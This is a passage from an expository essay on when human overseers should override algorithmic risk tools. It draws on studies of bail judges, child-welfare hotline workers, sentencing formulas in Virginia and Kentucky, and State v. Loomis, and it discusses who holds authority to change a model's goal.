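An overseer who is better than chance at spotting a model's errors can still make its results worse by overriding it. If a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, an overseer who reverses 100 answers at random can expect to correct 20 and spoil 80, which lowers the total to 740. If 40 of the 100 were wrong, she has done twice as well as random choice, but the total still falls to 780. If 60 were wrong, the total rises to 820.

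How strong a piece of private information must be depends on how often the model is right. When a model is right 80% of the time, the odds that a given answer is wrong are 1 to 4. To make an error more likely than not, the overseer needs a fact that is more than four times as common among the model's mistakes as among its right answers. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the fact must be more than 19 times as common. A broken leg would meet both standards, but a defendant's manner in court probably doesn't meet even the lower one. If the model assigns its answer only a 55% chance of being right, a fact about 1.2 times as common among the mistakes is enough.

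When one kind of error is worse than the other, the share of overrides that must be right depends on which recommendation is being overridden. If releasing a violent defendant is four times as bad as jailing a harmless one, overriding recommendations to release is worthwhile when more than 20% of the defendants concerned are violent, while overriding recommendations to detain is worthwhile only when more than 80% are harmless.

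A model's overall accuracy can also differ greatly from its accuracy for one kind of answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* discusses RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. Staff agreed with it 96.8% of the time, although its positive predictive value, the share of its predictions of reoffending that prove correct, was only 18%. If the two kinds of error were equally bad, staff could have done better by reversing even a random selection of those predictions, since about 82% were wrong. Someone who thinks missing a reoffender is more than about four and a half times as bad as a false alarm could defend following them. That disagreement is about where to set the threshold for predicting reoffending, and knowing more about individual prisoners wouldn't resolve it.

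### Bail judges who overrode a risk tool

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured the effects of judges overriding algorithmic bail recommendations in a large mid-Atlantic American city. They studied 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, decided by 62 judges. For each case, the judge received a recommendation and two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and the researchers counted either event as misconduct.

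A judge can be strict and still predict well, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

Judges had jailed some of those people, so nobody knew what they would have done, which is the problem of selective labels. The researchers used the fact that, within a shift, cases reached judges more or less at random. Their method went as follows:

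1. Take all defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off.
2. For each judge, work out what share of this group the judge released and how much misconduct there was among those released.
3. Plot the misconduct rates against the release rates and draw a straight line through the points.
4. Extend the line to a release rate of 100%, which gives an estimate of misconduct if every judge had released the whole group.
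5. Repeat for the other cut-offs.

The extension is short, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Other ways of drawing the line gave similar results.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, by Angelova and colleagues, has the same 90% and 10% figures.

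A rough calculation from the study's averages shows that the harm came from the harsh overrides. Of the defendants whom judges detained against the tool's advice, only about 10% would have missed court or had a new arrest if released. That figure is imprecise but unlikely to be much above a quarter, so these overrides fail the more-than-half test by a wide margin. Of the defendants whom judges released against its advice, about 29% missed court or had a new arrest and 71% did neither. These lenient overrides pass the test if wrongly releasing someone is as bad as wrongly detaining someone.

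The judges could do worse than the tool by freeing people from the riskier group and jailing people from the safer one. A judge who frees 100 people from the first group and jails 100 from the second can expect 29 cases of misconduct. If she follows the tool and does the reverse, she frees just as many people and can expect 10 cases.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and used its inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used facts the tool lacked. The researchers showed this by training a model to imitate each group of judges from the tool's inputs alone. The weaker judges did worse than the model that imitated them, while the better judges outperformed theirs, so the other things the better judges considered must have helped.

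The reports and a survey suggest what those other things were. Weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted much misconduct, and more willing to release people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict it. In the survey, weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, and better judges to mental health, drug use and money.

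After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence while on release, weaker judges also released fewer unrelated defendants. Their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

The better judges may owe part of their advantage to the conditions they set on release rather than to better forecasting. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision, and these measures may themselves prevent misconduct.

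The judges might also have cared about things the researchers didn't count. When Angelova and colleagues weighted misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. Experience made no clear difference, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. A court could learn something from past results, but the figures for most individual judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably.

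### Overriding too much and too little

Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding about hiring. In a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, managers who often overrode recommendations tended to end up with worse hires overall. Comparing managers can't show which overrides were mistakes, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that frequent overriders usually know better than the recommendations.

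People also do poorly with algorithmic advice in many laboratory tasks. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone, and people helped by the algorithm. People helped by the algorithm did best in only 16 of the articles. A later meta-analysis found that combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks.

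Psychologists have described two opposite tendencies that could produce such results. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than the alternative. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) observes that researchers have found aversion mostly in forecasts of people's behaviour, where even the best model is often wrong, and automation bias mostly in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where someone could in principle find the right answer.

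Aversion to algorithms can lead people to give up accuracy knowingly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which users accepted worse forecasts in return for some control over them. Letting people adjust a forecast can therefore make them more willing to use the algorithm, whether or not their adjustments improve the forecast.

In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova report a 2021 experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich used short profiles to predict other people's results in a maths test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers matched the two so that their advice was almost identical. Students who had to accept the advice unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Students who could adjust it chose the model 7 percentage points more often.

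The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Students were less likely to intervene when the advice was badly wrong than when it was slightly wrong, even though a human check is meant to catch large errors. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' own account, adds that when students corrected a large error, they tended to change the prediction by less.

However, the students saw only short profiles of strangers and had no special knowledge of them, so when they disagreed with the model they were mostly guessing. The experiment is good evidence against expecting people to catch errors just because they are asked to look, but much weaker evidence about a social worker who has just heard an allegation that isn't in the model's data.

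### Child-protection staff with information the model lacked

A software fault tested such staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18 on the same scale, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores.

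De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. They also resisted some scores that were too high, investigating 57% of the reports the system had marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all the reports it marked as mandatory.

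After the tool arrived, workers investigated more of the highest-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones, so they were using the score. If they had ignored it altogether, the pattern above would have looked similar.

A "wrong" score here means one that differs from the recalculated score, which could itself misjudge the child. Some independent evidence supports the workers' choices, though. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the social workers who visited opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families.

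The workers were well placed to notice these errors because they had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the score existed. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated reports with overestimated scores much like correctly scored ones.

Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Teams could see a score for about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random. The score used the family's past records to estimate the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. It did not use the current allegation, so in every case the team had important information that the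 model lacked.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A wider index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams investigated about the same number of families as before, but chose them better. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited instead of 6%.

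Teams did this without investigating high-scoring children more often. The tool gave a score but no recommendation, so strictly speaking they had nothing to override, but they weren't following the score either. Meeting notes suggest that it changed what they discussed. Teams that could see the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation.

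They also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. That estimate is less certain than the main result, because the law didn't allow the trial to include a group of children whose cases were decided by an algorithm alone. But the trial is a strong counterexample to the view that a person with a useful model should simply follow its recommendations.

### Randomised trials in bail courts

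A trial can measure how a tool's advice affects a judge's mistakes even though nobody sees what detained people would have done if released. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 defendants into two equal groups and give the judge the tool's advice for only one group.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 |
| Released and offended | 100 | 105 |
| Released and did not offend | 600 | 615 |

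With advice, the judge releases five more people who offend and 15 more who don't. Because the groups are random, they contain about the same number of harmless people, so she must be jailing about 15 fewer of them. She therefore makes about ten fewer mistakes, and the calculation doesn't require knowing how any detained person would have behaved.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, to evaluate a risk-assessment tool, the Public Safety Assessment. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and in 24% when the judge could. Seeing the recommendation didn't significantly change the number of mistakes. Following the tool automatically would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent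 offences than the judge made, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A language model the researchers tested also did worse than the judge.

This result seems to contradict the study by Angelova and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 35% of cases, while the judge who saw its advice imposed it in about 26%. When few defendants would offend and both kinds of error count equally, the more lenient decision-maker tends to make fewer mistakes simply by releasing more people. For example, if 10% of defendants would offend, releasing everyone is wrong in only 10% of cases. Comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate, as Angelova and colleagues did, removes this effect. The Dane County tool might therefore have ranked defendants well but recommended bail at too low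 a level of risk. The trial also covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, and that judge may have been unusually good.

In Utah the same tool was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. Judges set cash bail for someone the tool would have released in 52.7% of all cases when they could not see its advice, and in 46.1% when they could.

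Of the defendants on whom judges imposed bail against the tool's advice, 14.8% were rearrested within two years, compared with 11.8% of those whom judges released in line with it. The judges may have noticed some real risk, but not much. If bail did not affect defendants' behavior, about 85% of these overrides imposed it on someone who would not have been rearrested in that period anyway.

Bail probably affects whether some defendants offend. Imai and colleagues distinguish defendants whom bail would stop from offending, those it would cause to offend, and those who would behave the same either way. Imposing bail on someone who will offend regardless doesn't prevent the offence, even if the forecast was right. Raw arrest rates can't show how many defendants belong to each group.

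### Admissions officers who were not swayed

In most studies, a person who departs from a score might be responding to the case or ignoring the score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, isolated the effect of the score. They built two similarly accurate models for a selective American university and scored 19,545 applications from the 2021–22 admissions year with both. The models put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

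Showing officers the higher of two conflicting scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero but could also be as high as about 1.1 points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect that large would matter a good deal to them. The experiment shows that officers did not simply follow the score, but the score may still have influenced them modestly.

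The study also cannot show that the officers chose well. The models predicted whom the university would have admitted in the past, and Lee and colleagues argue that admissions have no single correct answer to check against. The officers may have weighed the whole application carefully or barely looked at the score, and the results are consistent with either.

### Why the results differ

Access to private information explains a good deal of why some overrides help and others don't. The child-protection staff had a fresh allegation that the model lacked, while the students in Zurich had no extra information. The bail judges' reports contained some facts that the tool did not use, but only the better judges gained from them. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish useful facts that only a judge can see from noise such as tiredness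 or a defendant's demeanour. The model lacks both, and either can feel like insight, so an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to which one she has.

Doctors' departures from treatment guidelines are similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from guidelines for a heart-rhythm disorder had no measurable justification. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more.

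Feedback would help overseers learn the difference, but many get little. A bail judge gets none about the people she detains, and when a released defendant is arrested again, the new case usually goes to a different judge. A social worker who sends out an investigator can hear what the investigator found, but not what happened to the children nobody visited.

Without regular feedback, a few memorable cases can influence decisions too much. The weaker bail judges became stricter after hearing about one violent arrest, although that arrest was irrelevant to the next defendant. Judges are much less likely to hear about the hundreds of people who came to court as required.

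A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, so an overseer needs stronger evidence before overriding it. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the bail tool with a more sophisticated model, the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%. Errors are also easier to catch when their cause is visible. In Allegheny County, a worker could open the records and see that a family had a history the score didn't reflect, but she would have had little chance of noticing that the model gave slightly too much weight to a parent's age.

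The way a model gives advice can also help. In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make 25 hiring decisions each and varied the algorithm that advised them. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that advice changes people's minds only when they are unsure. They did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone. The task was made up, so the experiment shows that such a gain is possible but not how large it would be in real hiring.

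Overrides can also change who is harmed by a model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues cite two studies with opposite results. In Allegheny County, workers' judgement narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, judges overrode a lenient default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention.

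### Which designs can show that an override was correct

One good outcome is weak evidence that an override was right. If a judge releases a man against the model's advice and he stays out of trouble, he might still have had a 40% chance of getting into it. A single override is clearly right only when it rests on a fact, such as a broken leg, that would persuade nearly anyone who checked it. Otherwise, researchers can usually judge only whether a set of overrides did more good than harm.

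The number of overrides alone doesn't show whether they improve outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct hardly changed.

Trials that randomly vary whether people see a model's advice, like those in Colorado and Dane County, show whether the advice improves decisions, but not directly whether people were right to reject it. Randomly varying which score people see, as at the university, shows only how much the score influences them. The comparison of bail judges comes closer to showing whether overrides were right, because it estimates the net effect of each judge's departures from the tool. That estimate is reliable only if cases reach judges more or less at random, the line is extended correctly, and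 the judges and the tool have the same goal.

The most direct way to test overrides would be to record each one and then choose at random whether it or the model's recommendation takes effect. A court could hardly decide whom to jail this way, but a lender could use it for small loans. Suppose loan officers want to refuse 400 applicants whom the model would accept, and the lender breaks even if 90% repay. It lends to a random 200 of them. If 170 repay, the rate is 85%, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the officers were probably right to refuse the group. If 190 repay, a rate of 95%, they were probably wrong.

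## Overriding a model whose goal is believed to be wrong

A lender can check its officers' refusals against repayment records because the officers share the model's goal, which is to find borrowers who will repay. But suppose an officer fully expects a borrower to repay and still refuses the loan, because he could repay only by selling the van he works from. Repayment records can't show that she was wrong, because she disagrees with the model's goal, not its forecast.

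Overseers may override a model because its target leaves out something that matters. A target of loan repayment, for example, leaves out how repaying affects the borrower. The organisation may also have changed its policy since the designer trained the model. A right may be at stake, as when an official agrees that a claimant has probably committed fraud but won't stop her payments until she has had a chance to reply. Or mercy may be due, perhaps to a man who missed court because his mother was dying.

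An overseer disagrees with a model's goal, rather than its forecast, if she would still object knowing the forecast was right. A judge who thinks a defendant is too young for prison would still object, but one who thinks the tool has overestimated the defendant's risk would drop her objection.

### What an accurate forecast leaves open

Suppose two defendants, aged 19 and 45, each have a 60% chance of reoffending if they get probation. The judge imprisons the older one and gives the younger one probation because she thinks teenagers are less to blame for what they do. If the 19-year-old reoffends, that is not evidence against her decision, since she never doubted the 60%. A better model could only give her a more exact estimate of how much reoffending results from her leniency. But she should know that if she gives probation to 100 such teenagers, about 60 will reoffend, and she should be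 ready to defend that.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) similarly distinguishes predictions from recommendations. A recommendation adds a value judgement about what to do, so many different recommendations can fit the same prediction. Kentucky's bail judges could already see defendants' risk levels when a new policy in June 2011 began recommending that they not require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. Among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation by itself increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a bad outcome when they have followed a recommendation. The judges changed their decisions without a new forecast, and an overseer can likewise reject a recommendation without disputing the prediction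 behind it.

### Why front-line staff might be allowed to override a goal

General rules fit some cases badly because nobody can foresee every case. Aristotle's remedy was *equity*, in which a judge corrects the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have done if present. A model's objective is also a general rule. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a hotline worker in Allegheny County who was handling a report about a family whose child was already in custody. The risk score was 20, the maximum, but the worker wanted to close the report because investigating the home would do nothing for a child who wasn't living there.

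The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the best-known account of such decisions in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a book about teachers, police officers, social workers and other officials who deal directly with the public. He argued that these officials in effect make policy, because their instructions are often vague or contradictory and they never have enough time or money to follow them all. Their work also involves human situations too complicated for a fixed procedure. But he also described overloaded staff who ration their help, rely on stereotypes and favour the clients who are easiest to serve. His account gives reason to doubt that any model could remove discretion, and reason to monitor how staff use it.

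The other argument is that people are owed individual consideration. Someone who may lose her liberty or her children is entitled to have a person listen to her reasons, even if the decision turns out the same. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes that American agencies have traditionally looked at each family's strengths as well as its risks to tailor their help. It warns that risk scoring draws attention away from the social conditions that bring poor families to the agencies' notice.

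### State v. Loomis

Courts have considered this claim most directly in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him high on all three risk scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The trial judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

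Loomis argued that a score based on group data had denied him an individual sentence. The court agreed that the score would have raised a constitutional problem if it had decided the outcome. It noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tools don't take into account. The court expected judges to use similar discretion.

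That 10% concerns mistaken forecasts, but the court also objected to the goal. COMPAS predicts reoffending and identifies treatment needs, while a sentence is also meant to deter other people and punish offenders as they deserve. The court therefore called a risk tool a "poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence, and it would be a poor fit even if every forecast were correct. Judges may use the scores for matters such as the conditions of supervision, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

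Loomis still lost. The court accepted the trial judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Nobody can verify such a statement, and a judge who had given a score great weight could comply with the ruling by listing other reasons. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a difference that would be hard to enforce. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a risk tool, rightly criticises researchers for assuming without evidence that officials follow scores uncritically. Whatever judges do in practice, Wisconsin law requires them to look beyond the tool's goal when passing sentence.

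### What judges in Virginia and Kentucky did with their discretion

The main objections to letting people override a model are that discretion treats similar people differently, hides prejudice and lets officials replace a publicly authorised goal with their own. Evidence from Virginia's courts supports all three objections, but it also supports allowing discretion.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. Judges still made the final decision, and fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants who had high scores. If judges had followed every recommendation, then relative to older defendants, those under 23 would have seen their chance of incarceration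 rise by 15 percentage points and their sentences lengthen by 53%. The actual increases were 4 points and 12%.

These judges had good reason to override the formula. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity, Virginia's formula adds 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult. Youth may well predict crime that strongly, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence, so the judges were applying a legal principle that the formula left out. Stevenson and Doleac point out that researchers who ignore such principles may mistake a difference in goals for bad forecasting. Angelova and colleagues' comparison of bail judges is less open to this criticism, because the law there allowed judges to consider only misconduct, and most judges did worse than the tool even within each age group.

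Judges' freedom to override the scores had worse effects too. Virginia's judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Racial disparities didn't measurably change statewide, but they grew in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence. A separate tool for sex offenders was supposed to allow longer sentences for the riskiest, but average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency.

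Discretion did not bring clear safety benefits either. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. They estimate that strict adherence would have led to fewer people being incarcerated but longer sentences for the young.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a later study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges disproportionately refused it for Black defendants, who served about a month longer on average than similar white defendants. Ho found that about 14% of people reoffended when the judge accepted such a recommendation and almost 26% when the judge chose incarceration instead. Ho takes this as a reason to follow the tool, but the judges may have jailed people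 who were already more likely to reoffend.

In Kentucky, the public goal was leniency, but judges largely declined to adopt it. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had released everyone the tool recommended releasing. It rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%. Albright found that judges there overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. A judge may do this unintentionally, sincerely believing she shows mercy where it is due while seeing reasons for it more readily in some people than in others.

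### How hotline workers narrowed a racial gap

In Allegheny County, front-line judgement had the opposite effect. Cheng and colleagues compared the hotline workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the county would investigate every report scoring 15 or more. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. Their figures replace the original gaps between Black and white children, which were 20 percentage points under the rule and 9 under the workers.

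| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, 2016–18 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers who could see the score, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

A cut-off of 15 produces one of the largest gaps of any cut-off, but in the original data the workers' gap was smaller than the rule's at every cut-off from 10 to 20. Supervisors also used their power to reject the tool's strongest recommendation, closing the reports of 21% of the children it marked for mandatory investigation.

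Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021 to find out how this happened. Some workers were consciously trying to reduce racial disparities, while others narrowed the gap without intending to. Most thought the tool scored families too high if they had used a lot of public services, which is more common among poor and Black families. Some also took prejudice in the reports into account. One caseworker had a report about a white boy who needed nine root canals and hadn't seen a dentist in five years. The caseworker thought the dentist, who knew this, had never reported it because the boy was white.

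These disputes are partly about forecasts. A worker who raised a low score because a mother was withholding her daughter's medicine had a fact the model lacked. But the workers also had a different goal. They cared most about whether a child was safe now, while the model predicted removal from home or another report within two years.

This difference makes the accuracy figures hard to use. In the first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the better data, the score was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues decline to say which was better, and add that marking workers on the model's target judges them against a goal they aren't pursuing.

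Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. The objection is fair, although two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool. The three compared reports from before and after the tool's introduction, between 2010 and 2020, and found that it reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, roughly half its previous size. Most of the change was among high-risk reports, where the tool's default was to investigate. Grimon and Mills likewise found that giving workers a score reduced racial disparities among low-risk children in the Colorado county they studied, though few of the children there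 were Black.

So the workers seem to have corrected some of the tool's mistakes, and using the tool may have helped them avoid some of their own. A smaller gap between the races is an improvement only if the children in question didn't need investigating, but Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that missed cases and needless investigations became less common for both races.

It is uncertain why hotline workers narrowed a gap that judges widened. Cheng and colleagues suspect that collaboration helped. At least two people looked at each report, and workers often asked colleagues about doubtful ones, so one person's prejudice was less likely to determine the decision.

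### A judge, a recruiter and a caseworker

Consider again the judge who thinks her court's tool should recommend detention at a risk of 30%, not 20%. Suppose 1,000 defendants a year fall between the two figures, and four of the court's ten judges act on this view. About 400 of the defendants will go home and 600 will go to jail, based only on which judge hears their case. The claim that defendants deserve individual consideration doesn't support her much, because she treats everyone in that range alike. It would support her more if she released one defendant because he was the only carer of a disabled child.

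Her better argument is that the law usually leaves the decision to her and treats the tool's threshold only as advice. Where it does, she may act on her own view, but she should say openly that she rejects the threshold and press the court to agree on one. If a statute sets the threshold at 20%, she should apply it unless the defendant's own circumstances give her a lawful reason not to or detaining him would violate his rights.

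A recruiter has a stronger case for overriding the model if her employer has told her to diversify a workforce that the model was trained to copy, because the employer has already changed the goal the model was built for. Suppose 200 people apply and the model's choices match exactly what the company would have done in the past. The recruiter replaces 15 recommended men with 15 women who fit the job description better. This changes 30 of the 200 decisions, so accuracy measured against past decisions falls from 100% to 85% only because she followed her instructions.

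The recruiter can't do whatever she likes in the name of diversity. American law, for example, generally forbids her to prefer an applicant because of race or sex, so she needs reasons that concern the job. If she has to correct the model every week, her employer should replace it. Otherwise applicants' chances will depend on whether their recruiter took the new policy seriously.

The hardest case is a caseworker who thinks the whole programme is unjust. Suppose a model selects benefit claimants for strict checks on whether they are looking for work, and those who miss an appointment lose money. The legislature approved this and the forecasts are good, but she believes no one should go hungry over a missed appointment. If she falsely records that everyone attended, her claimants keep their money while other caseworkers' claimants lose theirs for missing appointments. A colleague who thinks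 the programme is too lenient could claim the same freedom and cut off people whom the law protects.

She can still use every exception the rules allow, explain to claimants how to appeal, and ask for other work. Her duty to carry out the programme is much weaker if it is unlawful. Robodebt's officials couldn't appeal to a public mandate for income averaging, because the legislation didn't permit it. Legality doesn't settle every case, either. In 1940 Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese consular official in Lithuania, issued thousands of transit visas to Jewish refugees against his instructions, and hardly anyone now thinks he should have obeyed. But few front-line disagreements have such high stakes, and people who secretly break rules tend to overrate the merits of their cause.

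### Who may change the goal

These examples suggest that staff should correct single cases and report patterns, while the body with authority over the goal decides whether to change it. This keeps most of the value of discretion and gives that body information it can't get elsewhere. When judges across Virginia spare young defendants, for instance, the state's sentencing commission learns that its formula conflicts with how courts understand blame. It can then change the formula or tell judges why it won't.

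A *body with authority* is one that the law or the organisation's own rules empower to set the goal for everyone, and that is accountable for it. For a court tool, this may be a legislature, a sentencing commission or a higher court. In a company, it is senior management, acting within the law. A vendor may be able to change a target in a software update, but that does not give it the authority to do so. The deployer should treat such an update as a change of policy and approve it first. In Allegheny County, the second version of the tool, in use from late 2018, dropped receipt of public assistance as an input. No hotline worker could have made that change for every family by overriding scores.

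The people a model scores should also have a say. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises approaches that take a system's ends as given and evaluate only how well it serves them. By the time an applicant can appeal, someone else has usually decided what counts as need or merit.

It can be hard to tell whether a reason for overriding the model is specific to one case or part of a pattern. One test is for the overseer to try writing her reason as a rule and estimate how many people it would cover. "His mother was dying" would cover few defendants, but "he is under 23" would cover a large share of them, so the second reason belongs in the policy, even if a judge is right to act on it in the meantime. Each staff member sees only some of the cases and may not notice a pattern, so somebody has to collect their reasons and count them.

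### When the authority does not respond

The division can fail badly if nobody acts on the reports. Robodebt continued despite the tribunal's rulings against it, and people who hadn't challenged their debts went on paying.

An authority's silence changes what staff may reasonably do, but it doesn't entitle them to set a new goal. They should first put the problem in writing, with the number of cases and the harm, and ask for an answer by a certain date. If none comes, they can take it to someone with power over that authority, such as an auditor, an ombudsman, a regulator or a legislative committee. Meanwhile, they can keep correcting individual cases within their powers, record the true reason each time, and tell the people affected how to appeal. Recording an override as "client cooperative" when the real reason was "this rule is unjust" hides the pattern the authority needs to see.

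How much further staff may go depends on the harm. If a model sends people needless letters, staff can keep using it while they complain. If its decisions take away people's homes or children on a basis staff have good grounds to think unlawful, they should openly refuse to apply it. If internal routes have failed, they should also disclose the problem outside the organisation. Open refusal lets others judge whether staff were right, but staff can lose their jobs for it, so an organisation shouldn't rely on it as its only safeguard.

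It is better to decide in advance what happens if managers don't respond to repeated overrides. For example, a county could require its managers to publish a reply within 60 days if supervisors reject the same recommendation for the same reason in a fifth of cases. If the managers missed that deadline, the recommendation would lapse.

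## What makes a power to override effective

A county can learn from its supervisors' overrides only if the supervisors can make them. Many organisations formally allow somebody to overrule a model, but that person may not have time to look at the case, or the software may ignore the correction.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a test for whether such a power is real. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. An overseer is then effective if she has all four of the following:

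- *causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- *epistemic access*: she knows enough to recognise a problem and choose a remedy
- *self-control*: she can decide what to do and carry it out
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly

The first three are close to the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues describe an effective overseer as a morally responsible one with fitting intentions.

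### How each condition can fail

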